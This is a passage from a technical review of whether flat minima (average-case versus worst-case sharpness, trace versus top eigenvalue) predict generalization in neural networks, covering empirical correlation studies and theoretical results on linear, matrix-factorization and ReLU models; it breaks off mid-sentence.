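The norm helped little in this study. On its own it had a correlation of 0.073 overall and 0.052 controlled, and the first two rows of the table are nearly the same with and without it. Adding it to the magnitude-aware worst case reduced the overall correlation from 0.484 to −0.158. For the magnitude-aware average case with the norm, one of the paper's tables gives an overall correlation of 0.410, while another, which averages five repeats, gives −0.168 under the same name. The difference is far too large to be noise, so this version does not reliably support the 2017 combination.

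The controlled correlations for each hyperparameter show where the worst case gains its advantage. These are the versions without the norm:

| What varies | Worst case, same allowance | Average case, same allowance | Worst case, magnitude-aware | Average case, magnitude-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.532 | 0.501 | 0.570 | 0.490 |
| Dropout | −0.326 | −0.033 | 0.148 | −0.215 |
| Learning rate | 0.711 | 0.744 | 0.762 | 0.505 |
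| Depth | 0.776 | 0.200 | 0.824 | 0.896 |
| Optimizer | 0.296 | 0.346 | 0.297 | 0.186 |
| Weight decay | 0.592 | 0.609 | 0.741 | 0.147 |
| Width | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.269 | 0.195 |

When every weight gets the same perturbation size, the worst-case measure leads because of the depth and width rows. But Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude comparisons between networks of different depth or width, because such networks have different loss surfaces. Over the other five rows, the average-case measure leads, with a mean of 0.433 against 0.361 for the worst case. Most of that lead comes from the dropout row, where neither measure works. Without that row too, the two are almost level, at 0.550 and 0.533.

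The average case compares less well with the worst case in the magnitude-aware columns, scoring 0.223 over the same five rows against 0.504. The magnitude-aware worst case is the best of the four measures overall and the only one with a positive correlation in every row. This study's results therefore support the worst case, but much of the evidence depends on letting larger weights be perturbed more.

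The best measure, the magnitude-aware worst case, is still far from perfect. The researchers compared it with the true generalization gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points, which had a controlled correlation of 0.487 and an overall correlation of 0.714. The measure's controlled correlation was higher than this, but its overall correlation was much lower. It is therefore better at judging the effect of a single change than at comparing networks that differ in many ways.

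A hyperparameter might change both the sharpness and the gap without either affecting the other, so Jiang and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They measured how much knowing which of two networks is sharper helps predict which has the larger gap, when up to two of their hyperparameters are already known. The score runs from 0 to 1, and each measure receives its lowest score over all choices of known hyperparameters. The magnitude-aware worst case scored 0.054 and the average case 0.024. With the same allowance for every weight and the norm included, both scored 0.022. These scores are low, but even the true gap plus noise of 5 percentage points scored only 0.050. The test still doesn't establish causation, because at least five of the seven hyperparameters remain unknown in each comparison.

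The ranking also depends on when training stops. In networks trained only to a loss of 0.1, the average case with the norm moved slightly ahead of the worst case with the norm. Its overall correlation was 0.310 against 0.300, and its controlled correlation was 0.243 against 0.218. The magnitude-aware worst case kept its lead over the magnitude-aware average case, at 0.361 against 0.288 overall and 0.256 against 0.153 controlled.

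### Failures that an average correlation hides

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) criticized the Google study because a good average can hide settings in which a measure fails. They argued that a theory of generalization should hold in every setting it claims to cover, so researchers should look at where a measure does worst. They tested 24 measures on similar networks, and every one failed in some experiments.

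For example, the same-allowance worst case has a respectable controlled correlation of 0.406, but it tends to order the networks backwards when only dropout varies, as the dropout row of the table above shows. Each entry in that table is itself an average over hundreds of small groups, so it may hide further failures.

Another part of the criticism concerns noise in the test error. If two networks differ by less than a test set can resolve, a measure should not gain or lose credit for their order. Dziugaite and colleagues give each pair a value that depends on the difference $\Delta$ between the two gaps and the number $n$ of test examples:

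$$\left(1 - 2e^{-n\Delta^2/2}\right)^2.$$

With 10,000 test images, a difference of 3 percentage points has a value of 0.96, and a difference of 1 point only 0.05. Pairs below a threshold are excluded, and the rest get more weight the further they are above it. This removes many comparisons between similar networks. Practitioners often care about those comparisons, but no measure could get them right except by luck.

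Average-case sharpness did well in one study outside the usual image collections. Vakanski and Xian (2021), in *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, trained networks to tell benign from malignant tumours in breast ultrasound images. They varied only the depth, training 20 networks at each of seven depths, and the networks ranged from 68,000 to 152 million weights. In the first experiment, they used 3,574 images and trained each network until the error fell to 1%. Magnitude-aware average-case sharpness had the highest correlation with the generalization gap of the 25 measures, at 0.491 overall and 0.533 controlled. Without the adjustment for weight size, the correlations were 0.327 and 0.373. Adding the norm to either version made the correlation negative.

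The next two experiments used 562 images and a more typical training procedure, with dropout, batch normalization and early stopping (ending training when the error on separate validation images stops improving). In the third experiment, the networks also learned to outline the tumours. The correlation between magnitude-aware average sharpness and the gap fell to −0.372 in the second experiment and −0.342 in the third. Vakanski and Xian attribute the change in the second experiment to shallow networks that fitted the training data badly and so had small gaps. When they used test error instead of the gap, the correlations were positive again, at 0.381 and 0.211.

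They call this measure the most consistent of the 25, which is fair if one accepts the switch to test error. The reversal may be partly due to how they measured sharpness. Like Jiang and colleagues, they increased the noise until the training error reached 10%. A network that already makes many training errors needs little noise to reach 10%, so its measured sharpness partly reflects how badly it fits the data. Worst-case sharpness was not among the 25 measures, so the study is evidence that the average can work, but it doesn't show whether the average works better than the worst case.

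### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Most of the evidence so far comes from small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied models closer to current practice, many of them transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. They used 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet and 72 versions of CLIP, a model of images and their captions, fine-tuned on ImageNet. They also used 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 400 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks in each group had the same architecture and training examples, so they shared one loss surface. Their training methods could differ, for example in how they altered the images, but the researchers always measured sharpness on the unaltered images.

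This should have been a favourable test, because the measures were adaptive and the researchers chose the most promising version for their main results. That version ran a worst-case search repeatedly, on groups of 256 examples, and let each weight move by a small fraction of its own size (0.2% for the 56 ImageNet transformers). The correlation between this measure and test error was close to zero or negative, whether or not the researchers corrected for the networks' confidence.

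They also measured average-case sharpness at several radii and concluded overall that sharpness does not correlate well with generalization in these settings. In several cases, the sharper models did consistently better on images or sentences that differed from the training data. These results count against the strong hypothesis that sharpness and generalization are highly correlated across models. They do not favour either average-case or worst-case sharpness. The main version is also hard to classify as one or the other because, as explained earlier, a search over a box on small groups of examples can give a result closer to the trace than to the top eigenvalue.

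Sharpness did correlate with training settings, particularly the learning rate. A higher learning rate sometimes improved generalization and sometimes worsened it, so a measure that follows the learning rate will predict generalization well in one collection of networks and badly in another. Andriushchenko and colleagues also analyzed a diagonal linear network, a model simple enough to work out which measure should succeed, and concluded that the right measure depends heavily on the data.

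### Why the top eigenvalue follows the learning rate

A simple calculation explains much of the link with the learning rate. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, the slope at distance $x$ from the bottom is $\lambda x$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the distance to

$$x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x.$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature $\lambda$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 25, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda = -1.5$, so the distance grows by half. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a minimum whose top eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 for a learning rate of 0.01.

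Training also tends to push the top eigenvalue up to this limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks using gradient descent on the whole training set at once. The top eigenvalue usually rose to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there while the loss kept falling unevenly. Two networks trained in this regime with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 would have top eigenvalues that differ about tenfold, whatever they had learned about the data.

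The limit on the trace is much looser. Stability only requires each curvature to stay below $2/\eta$, so a network with one curvature at the limit and a network with a thousand are both stable, though their traces differ greatly. The trace may still follow the learning rate if all the curvatures rise and fall together. The limit is different with small batches or with optimizers that adjust the step for each weight, and it applies less directly to adaptive sharpness.

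This makes one result in the Google study look less impressive. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, sharpness predicted the generalization gap about as well as the learning rate itself, which is known before training starts. The prediction that a higher rate gives a smaller gap had a correlation of 0.733. The two worst-case measures in the table had 0.711 and 0.762, and the same-allowance average had 0.744.

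In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) tested whether a lower top eigenvalue causes better generalization. Higher learning rates lowered the top eigenvalue at every batch size they tried, but the improvement in generalization sometimes disappeared with large batches. The same happened with SAM, the training method based on worst-case sharpness. Increasing the batch size and the learning rate together could change the top eigenvalue without changing generalization. Very strong dropout lowered the eigenvalue but made generalization worse, and batch normalization improved generalization without consistently lowering the eigenvalue.

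Lowering the top eigenvalue did not improve generalization for every method and batch size, as it should have if a low top eigenvalue were enough. The experiments therefore weaken the case for small-radius worst-case sharpness as a cause of generalization, but they do not support the average instead, since lowering the trace could also fail to help.

### Radius matters more than average or worst

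The studies above differ in how far they disturb the weights, which may explain some of their disagreement. Cheng and colleagues varied this distance directly. They trained at least 48 networks for each of 12 combinations of architecture, optimizer and data set, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum (how much each step continues the previous one). They kept only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less, which left 24 to 58 per combination.

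They paired four measures of sharpness with four measures of complexity. The sharpness measures were the adaptive trace and adaptive top eigenvalue, which describe sharpness within a vanishingly small radius, and a large-radius version of each. The complexity measures were the norm of the weights, two other norms that ordinary layer rescaling does not change, and a "function norm", the overall size of the network's raw outputs on a fixed set of examples. Changing the weights does not affect the function norm if the outputs stay the same.

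They judged each of the sixteen combinations by its contradiction rate, the share of pairs in which the network lower on both factors has the larger gap. The VGG comparison in the previous section used the same rate.

Suppose network A has sharpness 1 and norm 1, B has 2 and 3, and C has 3 and 2. A is lower than B and C on both factors. B has lower sharpness than C but a higher norm, so that pair does not count. If the generalization gaps of A, B and C are 5, 8 and 4 points, A against B is correct and A against C is a contradiction, so the rate is 50%, the same as guessing. This method does not require choosing how to combine sharpness and norm into a single number, which Jiang and colleagues had to do.

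These are the rates with the norm of the weights as the measure of complexity:

| Network and optimizer | Trace, tiny radius | Top eigenvalue, tiny radius | Average case, large radius | Worst case, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 3.5% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| VGG13, SGD | 13.4% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| ResNet-18 without normalization, SGD | 49.5% | 33.0% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| VGG13 without normalization, SGD | 61.0% | 59.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
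| ResNet-18, AdamW | 28.9% | 30.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| VGG13, AdamW | 8.8% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| ResNet-18 without normalization, AdamW | 42.5% | 36.7% | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| VGG13 without normalization, AdamW | 17.0% | 17.0% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| WideResNet, SGD | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| WideResNet without normalization, SGD | 51.0% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
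| Vision transformer without normalization, AdamW | 24.5% | 17.9% | 39.5% | 20.2% |

(AdamW is a variant of Adam that handles weight decay separately. The first eight rows use CIFAR-10 and the last four CIFAR-100.)

In ten of the twelve rows, switching from the trace to the large-radius average changes the rate more than switching from the trace to the top eigenvalue. At the tiny radius, the top eigenvalue (worst case) has the lower rate in eight rows and the trace (average case) in three. At the large radius, the average case has the lower rate in eight rows and the worst case in four. Whether the average-case or worst-case measure looks better can therefore depend on the radius.

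The vision transformer is an exception to the rule that the choice between average-case and worst-case measures matters little. At the tiny radius, the trace has more than twice the contradiction rate of the top eigenvalue. Without normalization, a larger radius raises the average-case contradiction rate from 24.5% to 39.5%, nearly twice the worst-case rate.

At large radii, the random and worst-case disturbances also differ in length. If the random noise is half each weight's size and the worst-case budget is one half for all the weights together, the random disturbance in a network with 10 million weights is about 3,000 times longer, measured relative to the weights. If a larger radius helps, part of the average case's advantage may come from this extra length.

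Measuring sharpness without any norm helps test the claim that average width alone governs generalization. For a single measure, the contradiction rate covers all pairs of networks, so apart from ties, Kendall's $\tau$ equals one minus twice the rate. With the trace alone, the rate is above 50% in ten of the twelve settings and reaches 84.8% for the normalized vision transformer. In those ten settings, the network that was flatter by this measure usually had the larger generalization gap. The top eigenvalue alone, which measures the worst direction, also has a rate above 50% in ten settings.

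At the large radius, average-case sharpness alone has a lower contradiction rate than worst-case sharpness alone in ten settings. The rates are 5.8% and 12.3% for the normalized WideResNet, and 13.3% and 26.9% for ResNet-18 with SGD. This is the most favourable evidence for average width in any of these studies, though the unequal lengths of the disturbances weaken it. It also does not establish a general law, because the average-case rate rises to 38.3% for ResNet-18 with AdamW and 46.3% for the WideResNet without normalization, while the rate for the function norm alone never exceeds 29.1%.

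Overconfidence is a likely reason for the poor results at a tiny radius. Cheng and colleagues define the gap by loss, and overconfident networks have a high test loss because they are confident even when wrong. Such networks also look flat under cross-entropy. In the two-class model described earlier, doubling the weight from 5 to 10 made the adaptive trace about 37 times smaller. But with noise half the size of the weight, the same doubling barely changed the average rise in loss, from 0.065 to 0.062. Noise that large sometimes flips the predicted class, which raises the loss sharply when the model is confident. So a large radius may work better partly because overconfident networks no longer look much flatter than others. Dividing the outputs by their standard deviation, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did, and repeating the comparison with test error would show how much of the radius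 effect remains.

### How much the second factor adds

Cheng and colleagues argue that the 2019 study may have underestimated the joint view by combining sharpness and norm into a single number. Their contradiction rates are much more encouraging, but partly because their method drops every pair on which the two factors disagree. Suppose two measures are each wrong on 25% of pairs, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56.25% of pairs and both are wrong on 6.25%, so the contradiction rate among the pairs on which they agree is only 10%, although neither measure has improved.

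For ResNet-18 trained with SGD, independent errors would account for the whole improvement from combining large-radius average sharpness with the weight norm. Average sharpness alone is wrong on 13.3% of pairs, and the weight norm alone is wrong on 14.0%. If their errors were independent, the joint error rate would be 2.4%, and the actual rate is 3.0%. In VGG13 without normalization, the two factors complement each other better. Their separate error rates are 17.5% and 46.7%, which would give a joint rate of 15.7% if the errors were independent, but the actual joint rate is 3.0%.

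No pairing of a sharpness measure with a norm works well for the WideResNet without normalization. Among all sixteen pairs, the lowest contradiction rate is 27.7%, from the trace and the function norm, and the highest is 61.8%. A larger radius modestly lowers the rate for pairs that use the weight norm but slightly raises it for the best pair. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether fixing this requires better measures of the same two factors or a third factor. A network with both lower sharpness and lower norm than another can still have the larger generalization gap, so the 2017 combination does not hold everywhere, even when one chooses the measures after seeing the results.

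### What happens when the setting changes

A measure that ranks networks well in one setting can also rank them poorly after a small change. When Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with AdamW instead of SGD, the contradiction rate for the trace and the function norm rose from 1.2% to 44.1%, while the rate for the large-radius average with the function norm rose only from 1.5% to 3.6%. But without a complexity measure, the large-radius average linearly accounted for 86% of the variation in the gap among the SGD networks and only 2% among the AdamW networks. For the worst case, the share fell from 80% to 1%.

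Mixing architectures causes a similar problem. With the weight norm, large-radius average sharpness has contradiction rates between 3.0% and 6.0% within each of the four CIFAR-10 architectures trained with SGD. When the architectures are pooled, the rate is 29.9% for average sharpness and 27.7% for worst-case sharpness. Replacing the weight norm with the function norm lowers these pooled rates to 2.1% and 1.7%, respectively. In this test, the choice of norm mattered far more than the choice between average and worst case. Different architectures have different loss surfaces, so a failure to rank networks across them need not refute a geometric account of flatness.

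## Models simple enough to compute the answer

Comparisons of trained networks show how often flatter ones generalize better, but rarely why. In some simple models we can calculate which solutions have the lowest trace or the lowest top eigenvalue, and check how those solutions do on new data. A low trace leads to good generalization in several models where the true answer is simple, such as a rule with few nonzero coefficients or a low-rank matrix. But a ReLU network whose units have biases can have the lowest possible trace and still only memorize its training set.

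### Sparse or spread-out coefficients

A diagonal linear network multiplies each input feature by a coefficient and adds the results, as linear regression does, but each coefficient is a product of two weights, $b_i = u_iv_i$. Many pairs of weights give the same coefficient, so the rescaling problem appears here too.

Let the loss be the squared error summed over the training examples, and suppose that the squared values of each feature add up to 1 over the training set. The Hessian's diagonal entries are then $2v_i^2$ for the weight $u_i$ and $2u_i^2$ for the weight $v_i$, so

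$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = 2\sum_i (u_i^2 + v_i^2) \ge 4\sum_i |b_i|.$$

The two sides are equal when the weights are balanced, meaning $|u_i| = |v_i|$ for every feature. The trace of a balanced network therefore measures the sum of the absolute coefficients. Statisticians often penalize this sum because doing so favours sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero.

Andriushchenko and colleagues derive the matching result for the worst case. Once they correct for any imbalance between the weights, the top eigenvalue measures the largest absolute coefficient. If that coefficient is small, the solution has to rely on many features, which suits problems where many features matter about equally.

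The derivation assumes whitened data, in which the features are uncorrelated and have equal size. Only one set of coefficients can then fit the training data perfectly, so every network with zero loss computes the same function, whatever its sharpness. Testing whether sharpness affects which function is learned requires more coefficients than examples, so that different functions can fit the data perfectly.

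Take three features and two training examples. The first example has features (1, 0.707, 0.707) and label 2, and the second has features (0, 0.707, −0.707) and label 0. Every perfect fit has the form $b = (2 - 1.414t,\ t,\ t)$ for some number $t$. Here are four of them, with balanced weights:

| Coefficients | Trace | Top eigenvalue | Adaptive trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| (0, 1.414, 1.414) | 11.3 | 5.66 | 16 |
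| (0.83, 0.83, 0.83) | 9.9 | 6.63 | 8.2 |
| (1, 0.707, 0.707) | 9.7 | 6.83 | 8 |

Of all the perfect fits, the sparse one in the first row has the lowest trace, and the one in the second row has the lowest top eigenvalue. (The third row has the smallest largest coefficient but not the lowest top eigenvalue, because the features here overlap and the whitened formula no longer holds exactly.)

Which fit generalizes depends on how the labels were generated. If they depend only on the first feature, the fit with the lowest trace is exactly right. If they depend equally on the second and third features and not on the first, the fit with the lowest top eigenvalue is exactly right. On new inputs whose features are independent with variance 1, choosing the wrong one of these two fits gives an expected squared error of 8 in both cases.

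The choice of correction for rescaling also matters, as the last column shows. The usual adaptive trace depends on the sum of the squared coefficients. This trace is the same for the first two fits and lowest for the fourth, so it does not favour sparse solutions. Andriushchenko and colleagues get the sum of absolute coefficients only by choosing a different scaling for this model.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 diagonal linear networks on a problem with 200 coefficients, 90% of them zero, using different learning rates and starting weights. The rescaled trace had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss, which means it put about 90% of pairs of networks in the right order. The plain trace had a weaker correlation. The rescaled trace and the rescaled top eigenvalue could rank networks in opposite orders. They conclude that no measure of sharpness correlates with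 better generalization for every distribution of data.

### How stochastic descent limits the trace

Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that SGD with one example per step and learning rate $\eta$ is stable at a minimum only if the trace of the Hessian is below $2/\eta$. For full-batch gradient descent, this limit applies only to the top eigenvalue.

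A short calculation shows where this limit comes from. Let the loss be the average of $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ over the training examples, and let $g$ be the gradient of the network's output on one example. At a perfect fit, the Hessian is the average of $g g^\top$, so its trace is the average of $\|g\|^2$. If the weights are a small displacement $\delta$ away from the minimum, one step changes the displacement to $\delta - \eta\, g\,(g^\top\delta)$. Now draw $\delta$ at random with variance 1 in each of the $d$ weights. Its expected squared length is $d$ before the step, and after the step it is

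$$d - 2\eta\,\overline{\|g\|^2} + \eta^2\,\overline{\|g\|^4},$$

where the bars denote averages over the examples. Stability requires that this is no larger than $d$, so $\eta\,\overline{\|g\|^4} \le 2\,\overline{\|g\|^2}$. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the left side is at least $\eta$ times the squared trace. Dividing by the trace gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) \le \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

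With a learning rate of 0.1, single-example SGD can settle at a minimum only if the Hessian's eigenvalues add up to 20 or less. Full-batch descent limits each eigenvalue to 20. Because at most $n$ eigenvalues are nonzero at a perfect fit to $n$ examples, this also limits their sum, the trace, but at a level up to $n$ times higher.

In a diagonal linear network, the limit on the trace keeps the sum of the absolute coefficients below about $1/\eta$, however many coefficients there are. Wu and Su use this to prove an error bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of coefficients. The limit on the top eigenvalue doesn't give such a bound, because it allows every coefficient to be large at once. But their formula for the top eigenvalue requires at least as many examples as coefficients, in which case a perfect fit is normally unique. For networks with more coefficients than examples,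 the case against full-batch descent depends more on their experiment.

In that experiment, three of the true rule's 1,000 coefficients were 1 and the rest were 0, and there were 300 training examples. Wu and Su used large starting weights because small ones can lead to sparse solutions on their own. As they raised the learning rate, the trace of the networks trained with SGD stayed close to $2/\eta$ and the test error fell substantially. With full-batch descent, neither the sharpness nor the test error changed much.

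The trace may lose its advantage over the top eigenvalue if the features do not average to zero, because both measures may then favour the same solutions. Pixel brightness, for example, is never negative, so its mean is usually above zero unless one subtracts it. Wu and Su note that Nacson and colleagues had already shown, for such data, that a limit on the top eigenvalue also controls the sum of absolute coefficients. This happens because raising the output on an average input raises it on most inputs at once, so all the coefficients contribute to one steep direction. If feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$, the top eigenvalue is at least $\sum_i \mu_i^2(u_i^2+v_i^2)$, which is at least $2\sum_i\mu_i^2|b_i|$.

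### Low-rank matrices and the effect of depth

A matrix has low rank if a few patterns explain all its entries, as when a few tastes explain a whole table of film ratings. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns, and their sum is the nuclear norm, the matrix counterpart of the sum of absolute coefficients. A low nuclear norm favours low rank.

In *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) study how to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. They write the matrix as a product $LR^\top$ of two factors, which can be much larger than necessary, so many different products fit the measurements perfectly. They measure flatness by the trace, dividing each factor's part of it by one dimension of the matrix.

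If the measurements reveal the whole matrix, this scaled trace at a perfect fit is $2(\|L\|^2 + \|R\|^2)$. Its smallest value over all factorizations of a given matrix is four times that matrix's nuclear norm. With random measurements, the flattest solution minimizes a slightly reweighted nuclear norm. Ding and colleagues prove that this solution equals the true matrix once the number of measurements exceeds a constant times the rank times the larger dimension. For a rank-2 matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that threshold is the constant times 2,000, while the matrix has a million unknown entries.

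They prove exact recovery in several related problems, including networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. For matrix completion, where a random selection of the matrix's entries is observed, they prove only approximate recovery, although their experiments suggest that recovery is exact.

So a low trace can guarantee good generalization without a separate condition on the norm. But Ding and colleagues also prove that the flattest solutions in most of these problems have nearly the smallest possible weight norm, so we can't tell from the theorems whether flatness or small norm is responsible for the good generalization.

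Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extend the result to products of any number of matrices. Suppose that $k$ layers multiply to give a matrix $M$ with $d_1$ columns and $d_2$ rows, and that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every rank-one matrix. The smallest trace among all networks that compute $M$ is then approximately

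$$k\,(d_1d_2)^{1/k}\,\|M\|_*^{\,2-2/k},$$

where $\|M\|_*$ is the nuclear norm. This expression rises with the nuclear norm for every $k$ of 2 or more, so the flattest perfect fit has nearly the lowest nuclear norm at any depth. The width of the hidden layers doesn't matter.

Gatmiry and colleagues compare the flattest solution with the one that has the smallest sum of squared entries. For a 100 × 100 matrix and 1,000 measurements, the smallest-sum solution has an expected squared error 90% as large as that from guessing zero everywhere. For a fixed low rank, the number of measurements the flattest solution needs grows with the sum of the matrix's two dimensions, not their product. This does not show that flatness beats weight decay, because the comparison uses the norm of the final matrix, while weight decay penalizes the norm of the layers' weights. With two layers, minimizing the norm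 of the weights also minimizes the nuclear norm of the final matrix.

Depth has a very different effect in diagonal networks. Ding and colleagues show that if each coefficient is a product of $k$ weights, the lowest trace for given coefficients is roughly proportional to $\sum_i |b_i|^{2-2/k}$. The exponent is 1 for two weights, 4/3 for three, and close to 2 for many. In the three-feature example, adding a third weight to each coefficient gives the sparse fit (2, 0, 0) a trace of 15.1 and the fit (1, 0.707, 0.707) a trace of 13.6, so the sparse fit is no longer the flattest. Ding and colleagues tested this by finding the flattest solutions to problems with 1,000 coefficients, one to five of them nonzero. With two weights per coefficient, the flattest solutions recovered the coefficients exactly, but the error grew considerably as they added more weights.

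Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the difference to the off-diagonal weights. In a network of full matrices, these weights contribute to the trace even when they are zero, because changing them would still change the output. A diagonal network doesn't have them, so two networks can compute the same function with the same nonzero weights, yet a low trace favours sparse solutions in only one of the architectures.

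### ReLU networks without biases

Linear models leave out the switching on and off of ReLU units. The simplest networks that include it have one hidden layer and no biases, $f(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0, w_j^\top x)$. For inputs of equal length that point in random directions, Wu and Su prove that, up to constant factors and with enough examples,

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) \approx \sum_j\big(\|w_j\|^2 + p\,a_j^2\big), \qquad \lambda_1 \approx \sum_j\big(\|w_j\|^2 + a_j^2\big),$$

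where $p$ is the number of input features. Both expressions limit the path norm $\sum_j |a_j|\,\|w_j\|$, which rescaling cannot change. The trace is at least about $2\sqrt p$ times the path norm and the top eigenvalue at least about twice the path norm. Rescaling can therefore make such a network arbitrarily sharp, but it cannot make a network with a large path norm flat.

Since the path norm controls the generalization gap, the stable minima of both single-example SGD and full-batch descent generalize, however wide the network is. Ignoring logarithms, the error is at most of order $1/(\eta^2 n)$ for SGD and $p/(\eta^2 n)$ for full-batch descent. Full-batch descent's limit on the worst direction is therefore enough to guarantee generalization, but at the same learning rate the guarantee is $p$ times weaker than SGD's.

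Wu and Su consider it fairer to give full-batch descent a learning rate $\sqrt p$ times higher, which makes the two bounds equal. When they tried this on a network with 100 input features, 100 hidden units and 300 training examples, SGD still generalized better, even at very high learning rates, where its path norm was larger than that of full-batch descent. The limits on sharpness therefore explain only part of SGD's advantage in this experiment.

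*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies a task in which the input is a string of $p$ values, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The paper uses the trace as its measure of sharpness in all its theorems. For networks without biases trained on $n$ examples, it proves that every perfect fit with the lowest possible trace has an error of at most about $p/n$ on new strings, so somewhat more than $p$ examples are enough to generalize. The experiment used strings of length 30, 100 training examples, and SAM applied to one example at a time, a method that earlier theory had linked to a low trace. The trained network made no mistakes on new strings. Gradient descent with weight decay did equally well, and it also lowered the trace, although the method does not target it.

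*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) proves a similar result for a wider class of tasks and for normally distributed inputs. The tasks are multi-index models, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input space, as when a price depends on two weighted sums of a hundred features. The network has one hidden layer, no biases and at least as many hidden units as training examples. The number of examples equals the number of input features.

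Their first theorem addresses the rescaling objection. It concerns networks that fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data because their hidden units point away from the directions that matter. Rescaling the layers can make such a network flatter, but with ReLU units its trace stays at least about $\sqrt n$ times the lowest possible trace, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100.

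The second theorem covers labels that are a sum of functions, each depending on one direction of the input. If the label noise is low and the network can approximate this sum closely, every perfect fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has a small error on new data. Vardhan and colleagues have therefore proved a version of the weak hypothesis, that the flattest models generalize well. They have not shown that width ranks all networks correctly, since sharp networks may generalize too.

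### Biases let flat networks memorize

A bias is a number that a hidden unit adds to its input before applying the ReLU. Without one, the boundary between on and off passes through the origin, so a unit responds to about half of all inputs when the data are symmetric. With a bias, a unit can respond to only a single training example.

Wen and colleagues prove that, in the string task, even the lowest possible trace does not guarantee generalization if the network has biases. Some perfect fits with that trace have learned the rule, while others have one hidden unit for each training example and output zero for every other string.

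The tie has a simple explanation. Take the average squared error as the loss. At a perfect fit, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient. On an example $x$ with label $y$, an active unit with signal $h$ and output weight $a$ adds $h^2 + a^2(\|x\|^2+1)$ to this squared length, which is at least $2|ah|\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}$. The products $ah$ add up to $y$, so no perfect fit can have a trace below the average of

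$$4\,|y|\sqrt{\|x\|^2+1}.$$

A network reaches this minimum if its weights are suitably balanced and its active units do not cancel one another, whether each unit is active on one example or a quarter of the training set.

We can compare the two kinds of network on strings of length 30 with 100 training examples. The memorizing network's units here ignore any string that differs from their own example, even in just one place.

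| | Memorizes | Has learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 100 | 4 |
| Unseen strings | Outputs zero for all | All correct |
| Trace | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.22 | 3 to 4 |
| Squared norm, including biases | About 113,000 | About 12 |

The trace cannot distinguish the two networks, and the top eigenvalue is much lower for the one that memorizes. That network has a separate unit for each example, so its curvature is spread over 100 directions. In the other network, about 25 examples share each unit and their curvatures add up. The average-case measure is therefore uninformative here, and the worst-case measure is misleading. The norm does distinguish the networks, which fits better with the 2017 proposal to combine average-case sharpness with a norm than with the claim that average width alone is enough.

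When Wen and colleagues trained the network with biases using SAM on one example at a time, it failed to generalize. Two other changes to the architecture gave different outcomes:

| One-hidden-layer network | All flattest networks generalize | Trained with SAM, it generalizes |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Biases and simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Biases and simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

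The simplified batch normalization divides each unit's signal by its typical size over the training set. The proof for this architecture requires a special training set. The experiment did not, and the four strongest units in the trained network responded almost entirely to the two values that determine the label. The simplified layer normalization divides the hidden signals for each input by their overall length. In that architecture, memorizing networks are again among the flattest, yet training produced a network that generalizes. Because memorizing and generalizing networks both reach the lowest trace, something other than the trace must have led training to the network that generalizes.

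The memorizing construction requires every training input to be a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the inputs. Normally distributed inputs meet this requirement with probability one when there are as many examples as input features, just as three points in three-dimensional space are the corners of a triangle. Vardhan and colleagues say that such inputs do not meet it, and argue on that basis that the construction does not threaten their result.

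A memorizing network would also fail on such data. With 100 features, a training input lies at a distance of about 10 from the origin, while new inputs typically reach only about 1 in that input's direction, so a suitable bias keeps the unit off for nearly all new inputs. Vardhan and colleagues' theorems for networks without biases are unaffected, but their statement that the results extend to networks with biases appears to be wrong.

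### What a low top eigenvalue guarantees

A limit on the top eigenvalue does guarantee something even when the units have biases. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, prove that for a network with one hidden layer, inputs of length at most $R$ and training loss $L$,

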